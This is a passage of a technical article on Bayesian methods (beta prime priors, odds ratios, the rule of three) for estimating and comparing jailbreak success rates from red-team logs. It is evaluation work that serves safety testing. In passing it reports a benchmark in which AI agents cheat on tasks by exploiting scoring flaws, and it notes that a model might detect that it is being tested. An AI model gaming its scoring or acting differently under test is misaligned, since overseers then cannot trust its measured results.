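If every jailbreak does the same amount of harm, the expected harm is the expected number of jailbreaks times the harm per jailbreak. In the running example, the expected number in 1,000 further attempts is 57.7. Using the median rate would give 52, and mistaking the mean odds for a rate would give 62.5. For the model that failed all 50 attempts, the expected number is 981, even though its mean odds are infinite. The formula doesn't apply if the first jailbreak does all the damage, as when an attacker needs to obtain a recipe only once. The expected harm then depends on the probability of at least one jailbreak, which is 1 minus the probability of a clean run.

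### Rates and odds at the two ends of the scale

Rates and odds are almost equal below 1%, so the ratio of two such rates is close to the odds ratio. At high rates, the two ratios diverge.

The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, in December 2026. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The benchmark counts agent runs rather than jailbreak attempts, but the arithmetic is the same. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to a news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). Gemini's cheating rate is about 79 times Astra's. Its odds of cheating are 0.628/0.372 ≈ 1.69, against 0.008/0.992 ≈ 0.0081 for Astra, so the odds ratio is about 209.

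The odds ratio is the rate ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two models' shares of clean runs. Those shares are 99.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 37.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, so their ratio is 2.67. The odds ratio of 209 is less precise than it looks, because a published rate of 0.8% could be rounded from anything between 0.75% and 0.85%, which would put the odds ratio anywhere from 197 to 223.

| Test | Higher rate | Lower rate | Rate ratio | Odds ratio |
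|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks for chemical weapons | Gemini 4 Neon, 5.7% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Public red-teaming contest, November 2026 | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 11.4% | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | 38 | 43 |
| Cheating by agents | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | 79 | 209 |
| Prompt injection | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, 94.3% | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | 41 | 703 |

The last row comes from the same news report and concerns *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Together with the row above, it shows that the choice of scale can reverse a ranking. The gap between the models is about twice as large for cheating as for prompt injection by the rate ratio, but less than a third as large by the odds ratio. Because no rate exceeds 100%, the rate ratio can't go far above 40 when the lower rate is 2.3%, whereas the odds ratio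 has no upper limit.

For a large log, the choice between the mean odds and the odds at the mean rate hardly matters. Gray Swan reports 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, where an attempt is one message from a user. If all these attempts shared one rate, the two summaries would differ by about one part in 5.5 million. More data would not remove the difference between a rate ratio and an odds ratio.

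### When to use the odds

A good reason to use the odds is that they treat the two outcomes alike. If Gray Swan had counted clean runs instead of cheating, the larger rate would have been 2.7 times the smaller instead of 79 times, while the odds ratio would only have inverted, from 209 to 1/209. The odds can also be multiplied by any positive factor and still give a valid rate. Halving them takes a rate of 62.8% to 45.8% and a rate of 0.8% to 0.4%. Doubling a rate of 62.8% directly, however, would take it above 100%. These properties make the odds a natural scale for comparing models or for shifting a prior by a constant factor.

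The odds also simplify Bayes' rule for a single uncertain event. *Agentic Security* (2026) uses this to check the judge's verdicts in a red-team log. The *likelihood ratio* of a verdict is the probability that the judge flags a real jailbreak divided by the probability that it flags a harmless response. For simple pattern-matching judges, these probabilities are roughly 0.9 and 0.3, so the ratio is 3. If the true odds of a jailbreak are 1 to 24, the odds that a flagged response is a real jailbreak are 3 to 24, or 1 to 8. This multiplication takes r as known and applies to one response, while the beta prime update adds counts to the parameters of a distribution for r itself.

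The main argument against using odds is that people think in rates. A reader who sees an odds ratio of 209 may well conclude that one model cheats 209 times as often as the other, when the true figure is 79 times. Odds are also awkward to average over requests or scenarios. An agent that cheats in 25.6% of runs in one scenario and in every run in another has a mean rate of 62.8%, but its mean odds are infinite. Expected harm depends on the mean rate, so a risk assessment has to convert the odds back to rates anyway.

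No published red-team analysis appears to name the beta prime distribution. Feng and colleagues, Kher and colleagues, and *Depth, Not Breadth* all put beta distributions on rates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models repeated jailbreak attempts with ideas from physics, includes a beta distribution for the probability that one response to a given variant of a prompt is unsafe. It also measures how hard a prompt is to jailbreak by −log q, where q is the prompt's jailbreak rate for a single attempt. For rare jailbreaks, this nearly equals the negative log odds. At a rate of 1%, −log q is 4.61 and the negative log odds is 4.60.

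Broderick, Wilson and Jordan (2014), in *Posteriors, conjugacy, and exponential families for completely random measures*, proved that a "beta prime process" is a conjugate prior for what they call the odds Bernoulli process. This process models data with an unlimited number of traits, each present or absent, where a new data point may show traits that no earlier one had. A trait's weight is the odds that it is present, which suits their framework because weights can be any positive number. This generality is unnecessary for a red-team log with a single jailbreak rate.

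For most red-team reports, the simplest approach is to store a and b, state the rate with a quantile interval, and convert to odds when comparing models. An expected wait should be calculated as b / (a − 1), not by inverting the mean odds.

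## Which prior should be used, and what does a log with no jailbreaks show?

The running example used a BetaPrime(1, 1) prior for convenience. With 2 jailbreaks in 50 attempts, that prior gives a mean rate of 5.8%, and the other common priors give means from 4.0% to 6.0%. These differences are small compared with the width of the interval. With no jailbreaks, the choice of prior matters much more, and one popular prior gives no answer.

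### Flat on which scale?

A prior that is flat on the rate is not flat on the odds, which matters because analysts who want an uninformative prior often choose a flat one, giving equal probability to intervals of equal length. BetaPrime(1, 1), which is flat on the rate, gives probability 1/2 to odds between 0 and 1, but only 1/6 to odds between 1 and 2. Thomas Bayes argued for this prior in 1763 and Laplace used it in 1774. According to *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, a textbook section on the prior's history, Bayes seems to have had doubts about it, which may be part of the reason he never published the paper himself.

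A prior that is flat on the odds has the same density at every r > 0. Its total is infinite, so it is *improper*, meaning that it is not a probability distribution. The posterior is proportional to r^s (1 + r)^(−n), which is the form of BetaPrime(s + 1, h − 1), and is a proper distribution only if the log has more than one hold. Few red teams would knowingly choose this prior, because it gives odds between 1,000 and 1,001 as much weight as all odds between 0 and 1, which cover every success rate below 50%.

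The Haldane prior is flat on the log odds, so its density on the odds r is proportional to 1/r, which is improper. The posterior is BetaPrime(s, h), and the posterior mean of the jailbreak rate is the observed share s/n. This posterior is proper only if the log contains at least one jailbreak and one hold.

Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule in 1946 that gives the same prior whichever scale the analyst works on. The density is proportional to the square root of the *Fisher information*, which measures how well the data can tell neighbouring values of the unknown apart. For one attempt, the information about the rate is 1 / [p(1 − p)]. Converting it to the odds means multiplying by (dp/dr)², which gives 1 / [r(1 + r)²]. The square root is

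r^(−1/2) (1 + r)^(−1),

which is the form of BetaPrime(½, ½). Applying the rule to the rate gives Beta(½, ½), the same prior. This one is flat too, on the scale arcsin(2p − 1), as *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) points out.

| Prior | Flat on | Density on the odds, up to a constant | Posterior | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | p | 1 / (1 + r)² | BetaPrime(s + 1, h + 1) | Nothing |
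| Flat odds | r | 1 | BetaPrime(s + 1, h − 1) | At least 2 holds |
| Haldane | log odds | 1 / r | BetaPrime(s, h) | At least 1 jailbreak and 1 hold |
| Jeffreys | arcsin(2p − 1) | 1 / [√r (1 + r)] | BetaPrime(s + ½, h + ½) | Nothing |

Jeffreys' prior is consistent across scales, but that doesn't make it the only correct way to express ignorance. Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, show that Jeffreys came to see such priors as conventions, chosen by agreement like units of measurement. They also warn that it is dangerous to trust any default prior when the sample is small relative to what it has to estimate. Even a log of several hundred attempts is effectively a small sample for estimating the odds of success if it contains no jailbreaks.

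### No jailbreaks in 300 attempts

Suppose a red team makes 300 jailbreak attempts and none succeeds. The usual error bar is useless here because its width is a multiple of √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n], where p̂ is the observed share of successes and n is the number of attempts, and this is zero when p̂ = 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show this problem on real language-model benchmarks and recommend using a beta posterior from the flat-rate prior instead.

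With that prior the posterior on the rate is Beta(1, n + 1), whose density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. Integrating from x to 1 gives the probability that the rate exceeds x, which is (1 − x)^(n+1). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for x gives the 95% upper bound:

x = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)).

*The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) derives the same formula for a general error level. For n = 300, the bound is 0.99%, or odds of about 1 to 100.

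| Prior | Posterior after 0 in 300 | Median rate | Mean rate | 95% upper bound on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | BetaPrime(1, 301) | 0.23% | 0.33% | 0.99% |
| Flat odds | BetaPrime(1, 299) | 0.23% | 0.33% | 1.00% |
| Jeffreys | BetaPrime(½, 300½) | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.64% |
| Haldane | None | – | – | – |

The Haldane prior gives no valid posterior because the product of prior and likelihood, r^(−1) (1 + r)^(−300), has an infinite integral near r = 0. Jeffreys' prior gives a valid posterior, and its result is more favourable than the flat-rate prior's. The probability that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 is 56% under Jeffreys' prior, compared with 26% under the flat-rate prior.

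More clean attempts would not settle this disagreement, because the posterior keeps the prior's value of a as long as the log stays clean. The flat-rate bound remains about 1.56 times the Jeffreys bound whether the log has 3,000 clean attempts or 3 million. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, make the same point with a new medical dye that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The symmetric priors Beta(a, a) with a between 0 and 1 could all pass for uninformative, yet the upper bound falls from 1.8% at a = 1 toward zero as a approaches 0. They conclude that none of these priors is uninformative when the count is zero.

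### The rule of three

There is a well-known shortcut that involves no prior. The classical 95% upper bound is the rate x at which the probability of n holds in a row, (1 − x)^n, falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − x) is about −x for small x, the bound is approximately

x ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. For 300 attempts with no jailbreaks, it gives a bound of 1.00%, compared with 0.994% without the approximations. The flat-rate bound is slightly lower, at 0.990%, because its exponent is n + 1 instead of n. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) found in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that among the common uninformative priors, only the flat-rate prior and one proposed by Arnold Zellner agree with the rule, which they count in favour of the flat-rate prior.

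The two bounds are nearly equal but mean different things. The classical bound comes from a method that, in repeated use, gives bounds above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The Bayesian bound is a probability statement about this model's rate, and it depends on the prior. Both are upper limits, not estimates of the rate. After 30 attempts with no jailbreaks, the rule gives an upper bound of 10% because the log is so short. This doesn't suggest that one attempt in ten would succeed.

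The 3 is also too low as a limit on the number of jailbreaks in the next n attempts. With a flat-rate prior and a long clean log, the chance of at least k jailbreaks in a second log of the same length is about 1/2^k. The chance of more than three is 6.25%, which is above the 5% target, while the chance of more than four is 3.1%. Tuyl and colleagues therefore suggest a "Rule of Four" for forecasts.

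Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule of three to AI safety tests. A run with no jailbreaks on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the success rate. A tester needs 299 attempts to bring the chance of seeing no jailbreaks below 5% if the true rate is 1%, and 29,956 if it is 0.01%.

Kaur also measures how far a clean log should shift the odds between two jailbreak rates, one half the other. The shift is the ratio of the log's probabilities under the two rates. For 300 clean attempts, the odds shift by a factor of 4.5 in favour of 0.5% over 1%, but only 1.16 in favour of 0.05% over 0.1%. The shift needed to justify release depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as a needless delay, and the two rates start out equally likely, the log has to shift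 the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean attempts for rates of 1% and 0.5%, and 92,097 for rates a hundred times lower. A clean log is therefore strong evidence against common failures but very weak evidence against rare ones, even if the attempts were independent and the model did not detect the test.

No one can do these calculations unless the exact counts are published. Kaur looked at nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result that gave both the number of harmful responses and the number of trials.

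### How long until the first jailbreak?

After 300 attempts with no jailbreaks, the expected wait b / (a − 1) is infinite under both the flat-rate prior, where a is 1, and Jeffreys' prior, where a is ½. Under the flat-rate prior, the probability that the next k attempts are all holds is 301 / (301 + k). The expected wait is the sum of these probabilities over k = 1, 2, 3, …, and they shrink too slowly for the sum to converge. The wait is infinite because 300 attempts can't rule out jailbreak rates very close to zero, so it doesn't mean that the model is unbreakable.

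The median wait is a better figure to report. Under the flat-rate prior, setting 301 / (301 + k) to one half gives k = 301, so there is an even chance of a jailbreak within the next 301 attempts. Under Jeffreys' prior, the median is about 900 attempts. A red team can also report the chance of at least one jailbreak over whatever number of attempts matters to the reader. For the next 1,000 attempts, that chance is 77% under the flat-rate prior and 52% under Jeffreys'.

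Under any beta prior, the chance of a clean run of k attempts falls to zero as k grows, however long the original log was. Singpurwalla and Lai (2020), in *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation*, regard this as a problem for certifying software or drugs, since experimenters expect a long record of successes to make permanent success more likely. One remedy is to put a lump of prior probability on a jailbreak rate of exactly zero. If the lump is one half and the rest is spread evenly over all rates, n clean attempts raise the probability of a zero rate to (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99.7% for n = 300. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2024), in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference*, trace the idea to Jeffreys and propose their own variant. The lump is hard to defend for a chatbot tested on a large pool of requests, because the overall rate is positive if even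 one request has any chance of success. The near-certainty after 300 attempts also depends far too much on the initial one half.

### Building a prior from earlier evidence

A red team usually knows something about the jailbreak success rate before it starts testing. The flat-rate prior gives a 50% probability to rates above one half, which is far too high for a model trained to refuse. The team can use an *informative* prior instead, choosing the pseudo-counts a and b to reflect what it knows.

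Suppose the previous version of a model had 5 jailbreaks in 1,000 attempts under the same attack and judge, or odds of 1 to 199. Adding all 1,000 results to the new log would treat the two versions as the same model. The team could instead count the old results at a fraction of their weight, or state its expectations directly. For example, if it thinks the new version is as likely to be better as worse, the median odds are about 1 to 200. If it also thinks there is only a 5% chance that the odds are more than four times that median, the 95% quantile is 1 to 50.

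Two quantiles determine the two parameters. When jailbreaks are rare, the ratio of the 95% quantile to the median depends almost entirely on a. It is about 8.4 for a = ½, 4.3 for a = 1 and 2.8 for a = 2. The team's ratio of 4 therefore requires an a slightly above 1, and b then follows from the median. A short program finds both:

```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.optimize import fsolve
from scipy.stats import beta

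odds = np.array([1/200, 1/50])        # median and 95% quantile
target = odds / (1 + odds)            # the same quantiles as rates

def gap(x):
    a, b = np.exp(x)                  # keeps both parameters positive
    return np.log(beta.ppf([0.5, 0.95], a, b) / target)

print(np.exp(fsolve(gap, [0, 5])))    # about 1.12 and 163
```

The prior is BetaPrime(1.12, 163), which is equivalent to about 164 attempts, not 1,000. After 300 holds it becomes BetaPrime(1.12, 463), with an upper bound of 0.69% on the rate. The expected wait is now finite, at 463/0.12 ≈ 3,900 holds, but the 0.12 comes entirely from the prior, so the median wait is still the safer figure.

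Winkler and colleagues set the prior's mean instead of its median. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, so they use that as the prior mean for the new one, with a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75%. This gives Beta(0.042, 27.96), and after 167 patients without a reaction the upper bound is 0.11%. The prior carries only as much weight as 28 patients, but it unintentionally puts half its probability on rates below 1 in 500 million. Specifying the median prevents this, whereas a small chance of high rates can keep the mean up even when nearly all the remaining probability is close to zero.

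They also warn against using an upper bound in further calculations for the sake of caution. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, which made the danger look smaller than the 5.3% obtained with the posterior mean from an informative prior. A red team would make the same mistake if it used the upper bound as an old model's baseline rate, because any new version would then look like a bigger improvement.

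### Does an informative prior smuggle in confidence?

A developer can get a reassuring posterior by choosing a reassuring prior. *How segmented is my network?* (2026) shows how easily this can happen without bad intent. It estimates how open a computer network is from 97 connection probes, none of which got through, using a Beta(1, 99) prior centred on 1%. The posterior is Beta(1, 196), so the prior counts for 99 failed probes, more than the 97 observed. The upper bound is 1.5%, compared with 3.0% under a prior that is flat on the rate.

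FAO, the United Nations' food agency, notes in its guidance on Bayesian analysis that analysts tend to underestimate their uncertainty and choose priors that are too informative. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the flat-rate prior partly for this reason. They tested it on simulated data whose true rates came from quite different distributions and found that its intervals were too wide in small samples but improved quickly as the samples grew. Red teams can take little reassurance from these tests, because the rarer outcome had a rate of at least 5% in every fixed-rate test.

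The best reply to the objection is a *sensitivity analysis*, which repeats the calculation under several priors and publishes all the answers.

| Prior | 0 in 300: upper bound | 0 in 300: chance of a jailbreak in the next 1,000 | 0 in 3,000: upper bound | 2 in 50: mean rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat rate, BetaPrime(1, 1) | 0.99% | 77% | 0.100% | 5.8% |
| Jeffreys, BetaPrime(½, ½) | 0.64% | 52% | 0.064% | 4.9% |
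| Earlier version, BetaPrime(1.12, 163) | 0.69% | 72% | 0.102% | 1.5% |
| Centred on 1%, BetaPrime(1, 99) | 0.75% | 71% | 0.097% | 2.0% |
| Very confident, BetaPrime(1, 1000) | 0.23% | 43% | 0.075% | 0.29% |

After 300 attempts with no jailbreaks, four of the five priors put the upper bound between 0.6% and 1%, so a claim that the rate is below 1% doesn't depend much on the choice of prior. A claim that it is below 0.5% holds only under the very confident prior, so the log alone doesn't support it. In the last column, where the red team broke the model in 4% of attempts, that prior still gives a posterior mean of 0.29%, far below the observed rate.

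A mixture of priors gives some protection against this, but it can correct an optimistic prior only if the log contains jailbreaks. *The fairy tale of the mysteries of mixtures*, a blog post on the method, explains that mixing an informative prior with a vaguer one reduces the conflict when the data contradict the informative one. Suppose the team gives equal weight to an informative BetaPrime(1.12, 163) and a vaguer BetaPrime(1, 1). A log with 30 jailbreaks in 300 attempts is over 4,000 times more probable under the vaguer prior, so the informative prior loses almost all its weight. The mean rate is then 10.3%, compared with 6.7% under the informative prior alone. But a log with no jailbreaks in 300 attempts is about 94 times more probable under the informative prior, so the mixture ends up almost as optimistic as that prior alone.

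For clean logs, finding the prior at which the decision would change is more useful. *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) proposes asking an expert only whether such "borderline" priors are plausible, which is easier than asking for a whole distribution. Suppose a developer will release the model only if the upper bound is below 0.5%. With a BetaPrime(1, b) prior, 300 clean attempts meet that standard only if b is at least 298. The developer must therefore argue that its earlier evidence is worth nearly 300 clean attempts on this model, under this attack. If it can't, it needs about 300 more clean attempts.

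For a published log, the flat-rate prior is the best default because it gives a proper posterior for any counts, agrees with the rule of three and, when there are no jailbreaks, gives a higher upper bound on the odds of success than Jeffreys' prior. An informative prior should be reported beside it, with its a and b and the reasons for them, so that readers can subtract the pseudo-counts and add their own. If the log covers many requests, the prior for each request can be estimated from the results on the others.

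## How are two models, or two versions of one model, compared by their odds?

Suppose a red team records 12 jailbreaks in 200 attempts on a model. The developer applies a fix, and the team repeats the test with the same attack, settings and judge on 200 new requests from the same pool. This time it records 4 jailbreaks. The observed odds ratio is the odds after the fix divided by the odds before it:

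(4/196) / (12/188) ≈ 0.32.

An odds ratio below 1 means that jailbreaks have become less likely. But the two logs contain only 16 jailbreaks in total, so chance could explain much of the change. The team therefore needs a posterior distribution for the ratio. It can compare two different models in the same way.

### Why multiply the odds?

Analysts often assume that a fix or an attack multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. This always gives a valid rate, and it leads directly to logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes. With x = 0 before the fix and x = 1 after it, the model is

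log odds = α + βx,

and e^β is the odds ratio. Further terms can represent the language of the prompt, the type of attack or the model under test. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) uses a Bayesian regression of this kind for attacks on models that accept both images and text. Its priors give almost no probability to log-odds effects beyond ±4, which would multiply or divide the odds by more than 55.

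A decision about whether a fix is worth its cost usually depends more on the rate difference, because the expected number of jailbreaks avoided in N attempts is N times that difference. The same odds ratio can correspond to very different savings:

| Rate before | Rate after dividing the odds by 3 | Jailbreaks avoided per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% | 150 |
| 50% | 25% | 250 |
| 6% | 2.1% | 39 |
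| 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.4 |

A real effect may not multiply the odds by a constant. For example, an output filter that catches two thirds of harmful responses, whatever the attack, divides the jailbreak success rate by three. When jailbreaks are rare, this is almost the same as dividing the odds by three. But at a success rate of 90%, the filter would lower the rate to 30%, while dividing the odds by three would lower it only to 75%.

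Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional*, compared percentage points and log odds on twelve models. Each model received 400 plain harmful requests and then the same requests inside published jailbreak templates. The templates raised the jailbreak rate by between 7.6 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 1.8% to 9.4%) and 59.0 points (Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 11.8% to 70.8%). The log odds rose by between 1.7 and 2.9, so the templates multiplied the odds by between 5.7 and 18.1. Pal concludes that log odds are the best scale for this comparison.

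The figures support log odds over percentage points, but not over a simple ratio of rates. That ratio ranges only from 3.9 to 7.0 across the twelve models, a narrower spread than that of the odds ratios. Pal objects to rate ratios because a rate cannot exceed 100%, and seven times Gemma-2-2B's starting rate of 16.8% would be 118%. The odds ratio is therefore safer for predicting what an attack will do to another model.

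### The posterior for the odds ratio

With a flat prior on each jailbreak success rate, the posterior for the odds is BetaPrime(13, 189) before the fix and BetaPrime(5, 197) after it. The logarithm of the ratio of these odds has a simple mean and variance, although the ratio itself doesn't have a beta prime distribution.

The mean of r^t for a beta prime distribution, given earlier, is Γ(a + t) Γ(b − t) / [Γ(a) Γ(b)]. Since r^t is e^(t log r), this is the moment generating function of log r. Taking its logarithm and differentiating once and twice at t = 0 gives

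mean of log r = ψ(a) − ψ(b),

variance of log r = ψ′(a) + ψ′(b).

Here ψ, the *digamma function*, is the derivative of log Γ, and ψ′, the *trigamma function*, is the derivative of ψ. For a whole number a,

ψ(a) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(a − 1) − 0.5772,

ψ′(a) = 1/a² + 1/(a + 1)² + 1/(a + 2)² + …

Unless a is small, ψ(a) is close to log(a − ½) and ψ′(a) is close to 1/(a − ½). With a flat prior on the rate, the variance of the log odds is therefore about 1/(s + ½) + 1/(h + ½), which is the classical formula with ½ added to each count.

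In the example, the mean log odds are −2.713 before the fix and −3.775 after it. The mean of the log odds ratio is the difference, −1.061, and e^(−1.061) ≈ 0.35 is a natural centre for the ratio. If the two posteriors are independent, their variances add:

0.0800 + 0.0053 + 0.2213 + 0.0051 = 0.3117.

The log odds ratio has a standard deviation of 0.558. Treating it as normal gives an approximate 95% interval of −1.061 ± 1.96 × 0.558, which converts to odds ratios from 0.12 to 1.03. The two terms for the jailbreaks, 0.0800 and 0.2213, make up 97% of the variance, and the hundreds of holds contribute the rest. The precision of the comparison therefore depends mostly on how many jailbreaks the team has seen.

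The exact mean is also easy to find. Independence lets us multiply the mean odds after the fix by the mean reciprocal odds before it:

mean odds ratio = a₁ / (b₁ − 1) × b₀ / (a₀ − 1) = 5/196 × 189/12 ≈ 0.40,

where the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after. This is above 0.35 because the distribution has a long right tail. It also depends on which version is on top. The mean of the inverted ratio, before over after, is 3.41, whereas 1/0.40 is only 2.5. The centre of 0.35 inverts correctly, to 2.9.

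*Bayesian inference for categorical data analysis* (Agresti and Hitchcock, 2005) raises the same problem for highest-density intervals, which don't invert when the analyst swaps the two groups. Quantile intervals do invert, so they are better for an odds ratio.

The full density of the odds ratio θ is a single integral over the odds r before the fix:

θ^(a₁−1) / [B(a₀, b₀) B(a₁, b₁)] × ∫ r^(a₀+a₁−1) (1 + r)^(−a₀−b₀) (1 + θr)^(−a₁−b₁) dr.

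*Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026) derives an equivalent formula for clinical trials by starting from two beta posteriors and changing variables. In practice, sampling is easier than evaluating the formula.

### Did the fix help?

The code below draws a million pairs of rates from the two posteriors and counts how often the rate after the fix is lower.

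```python
import numpy as np
from scipy.special import digamma, polygamma

a0, b0 = 1 + 12, 1 + 188      # before the fix
a1, b1 = 1 + 4, 1 + 196       # after the fix

m = digamma(a1) - digamma(b1) - digamma(a0) + digamma(b0)
sd = sum(polygamma(1, x) for x in (a0, b0, a1, b1)) ** 0.5
print(np.exp([m, m - 1.96*sd, m + 1.96*sd]))    # 0.35, 0.12, 1.03

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
p0 = rng.beta(a0, b0, 1_000_000)
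p1 = rng.beta(a1, b1, 1_000_000)
ratio = p1 / (1 - p1) / (p0 / (1 - p0))

print(np.quantile(ratio, [0.025, 0.5, 0.975]))  # about 0.11, 0.35, 0.98
print(ratio.mean())                             # about 0.40
print(np.mean(p1 < p0))                         # about 0.978
print(np.mean(ratio < 0.5))                     # about 0.74
print(np.mean(p0 - p1))                         # about 0.040
```

The probability that the fix helped is 97.8%, and the probability that it at least halved the odds is about 74%. The sampled 95% interval ends just below 1, while the normal approximation ended just above it. A team that only checks whether the interval contains 1 would reach opposite conclusions from these two intervals, although they describe nearly the same evidence. Reporting the probability that the fix helped is more informative.

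The posterior mean reduction in the jailbreak success rate is 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 8 points. The fix might therefore prevent anywhere from about 1 to 80 jailbreaks per 1,000 attacks.

Howard (1998), in *The 2 × 2 Table*, gives an exact formula for the probability that one rate exceeds another. With flat priors on both rates, the probability that the fix made things worse equals the one-sided p-value of Fisher's exact test, a classical test for comparing two proportions, with one jailbreak added to the counts from before the fix and one hold added to the counts from after it. For the example this gives 2.2%, which agrees with the sampling result.

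On the unaltered counts, Fisher's test gives a p-value of 3.5%. Patricia Altham showed in 1969 that this p-value is also a posterior probability, but under a strange prior: Beta(0, 1) before the fix and Beta(1, 0) after it. This prior adds one hold to the old version's counts and one jailbreak to the new version's, which biases the comparison against the fix and helps explain why the test is considered too cautious.

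### How reliable are the intervals?

Bowyer and colleagues tested the competing methods on simulated benchmarks, where the true rates are known. They drew 100 true rates from a flat distribution and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true value.

For a single model, the usual 95% interval based on the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. Intervals from the beta posterior and Wilson score intervals, a classical alternative, both had coverage close to their stated level at every sample size.

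For two models, they gave each an independent rate and looked at the rate difference and the odds ratio. Normal-approximation intervals for the difference fell far short of their stated coverage in small samples. Intervals for the odds ratio based on Fisher's test are guaranteed to reach their stated coverage, but many were too wide to be useful, and some were infinitely wide (43.5% with 3 questions, 17% with 10, 6.5% with 30 and 1.9% with 100). The Bayesian intervals, from the same sampling method as the code above, performed well on both measures at all four sample sizes.

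Part of this success is built into the design. If the true rates are drawn from the prior, 95% Bayesian intervals must contain the truth 95% of the time on average. The tests mentioned earlier, which drew true rates from other distributions, are fairer. In those tests, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal approximation and often did better in small samples.

### Priors that link the two versions

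The calculations above gave the two versions independent priors, which can lead to absurd conclusions. Suppose the team learned that the old version's jailbreak rate was exactly 6%. If its prior for the new version's rate were flat and independent of the old rate, the team would have to be 94% sure, before testing the new version, that the fix had made the model worse. Howard makes this argument with infection rates in English and Scottish cattle. Two similar populations probably have similar rates, so learning one rate should change what we expect the other to be.

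Howard's remedy is to multiply the independent priors by

exp(−u²/2), where u = log(odds ratio) / σ.

This factor favours odds ratios near 1, and a smaller σ pulls the two versions' odds closer together. Howard suggests σ = 1 as a standard. In the example, applying the factor with σ = 1 to the flat-rate priors moves the centre of the odds ratio from 0.35 to about 0.44 and lowers the probability that the fix helped from 97.8% to about 96%. Replacing the flat-rate priors with independent Jeffreys priors would instead raise that probability from 97.8% to about 97.9%.

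The effect is larger in small samples. In Howard's main example, the first group has 3 successes in 18 trials and the second has 7 in 12. The probability that the first group has the higher true rate is between 0.7% and 1.1% under the three common independent priors, but 3.0% under the linked one. An informative prior is the cautious choice here because it raises the amount of evidence needed to declare a difference.

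Another approach puts normal priors directly on the average of the two log odds and on their difference. *A Puzzle of Proportions* (2021) warns that this test can lead to very different conclusions from one with independent beta priors. The test's default settings would suit red teams badly because they centre the average log odds on zero, a rate of 50%, with a standard deviation of 1. A jailbreak rate of 2% is then about 3.9 standard deviations from the centre. A red team that uses this approach should first move the centre to a realistic rate.

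### The same requests before and after

Many teams rerun the same requests after a fix instead of drawing new ones. The two logs are then no longer independent, because a request that was easy before the fix will often still be easy afterwards. The team should record the outcomes as pairs, with one pair for each request. Here are three ways in which 200 requests could produce 12 jailbreaks before the fix and 4 after it:

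| Jailbreak both times | Only before | Only after | Neither time | Probability that the fix helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 | 184 | 97.5% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 187 | 99.4% |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 188 | 99.8% |

Altham published the method behind these probabilities in 1971, and Agresti and Hitchcock describe it. The two overall rates differ only because some requests changed outcome, so only those requests bear on the direction of the effect. In the second row, with a flat prior, the share of those requests that changed from jailbreak to hold has a Beta(10, 2) posterior, and the probability that this share exceeds one half is 99.4%. The usual summary, 12 in 200 against 4 in 200, does not show the difference between these rows.

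Pairs also allow each request to have its own odds. Suppose a request has odds r before the fix and θr after it, with the same θ for every request. The probability of a jailbreak only after the fix, divided by the probability of one only before it, is

[1/(1 + r) × θr/(1 + θr)] / [r/(1 + r) × 1/(1 + θr)] = θ.

The unknown r cancels, so the changed requests give a direct estimate of θ. In the second row, those requests alone give θ the posterior BetaPrime(2, 10), with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.70. The observed ratio is 1/9, well below the 0.32 from the overall counts. Both can be correct, because 1/9 describes the effect on a single request, while 0.32 compares averages over requests of unequal difficulty.

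Bowyer and colleagues also simulated paired results, usually with a positive correlation between the two models. The classical intervals again failed in small samples. They recommend the paired Bayesian analysis because it can give narrower intervals, since the difficulty of each question cancels out. They consider the unpaired analysis a reasonable substitute. Pal's experiment used the same requests in both rounds, but the published standard errors for the log-odds shifts were calculated as if the rounds were independent samples. If outcomes were positively correlated across the rounds, those standard errors are probably too large.

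### When the size of the effect is known

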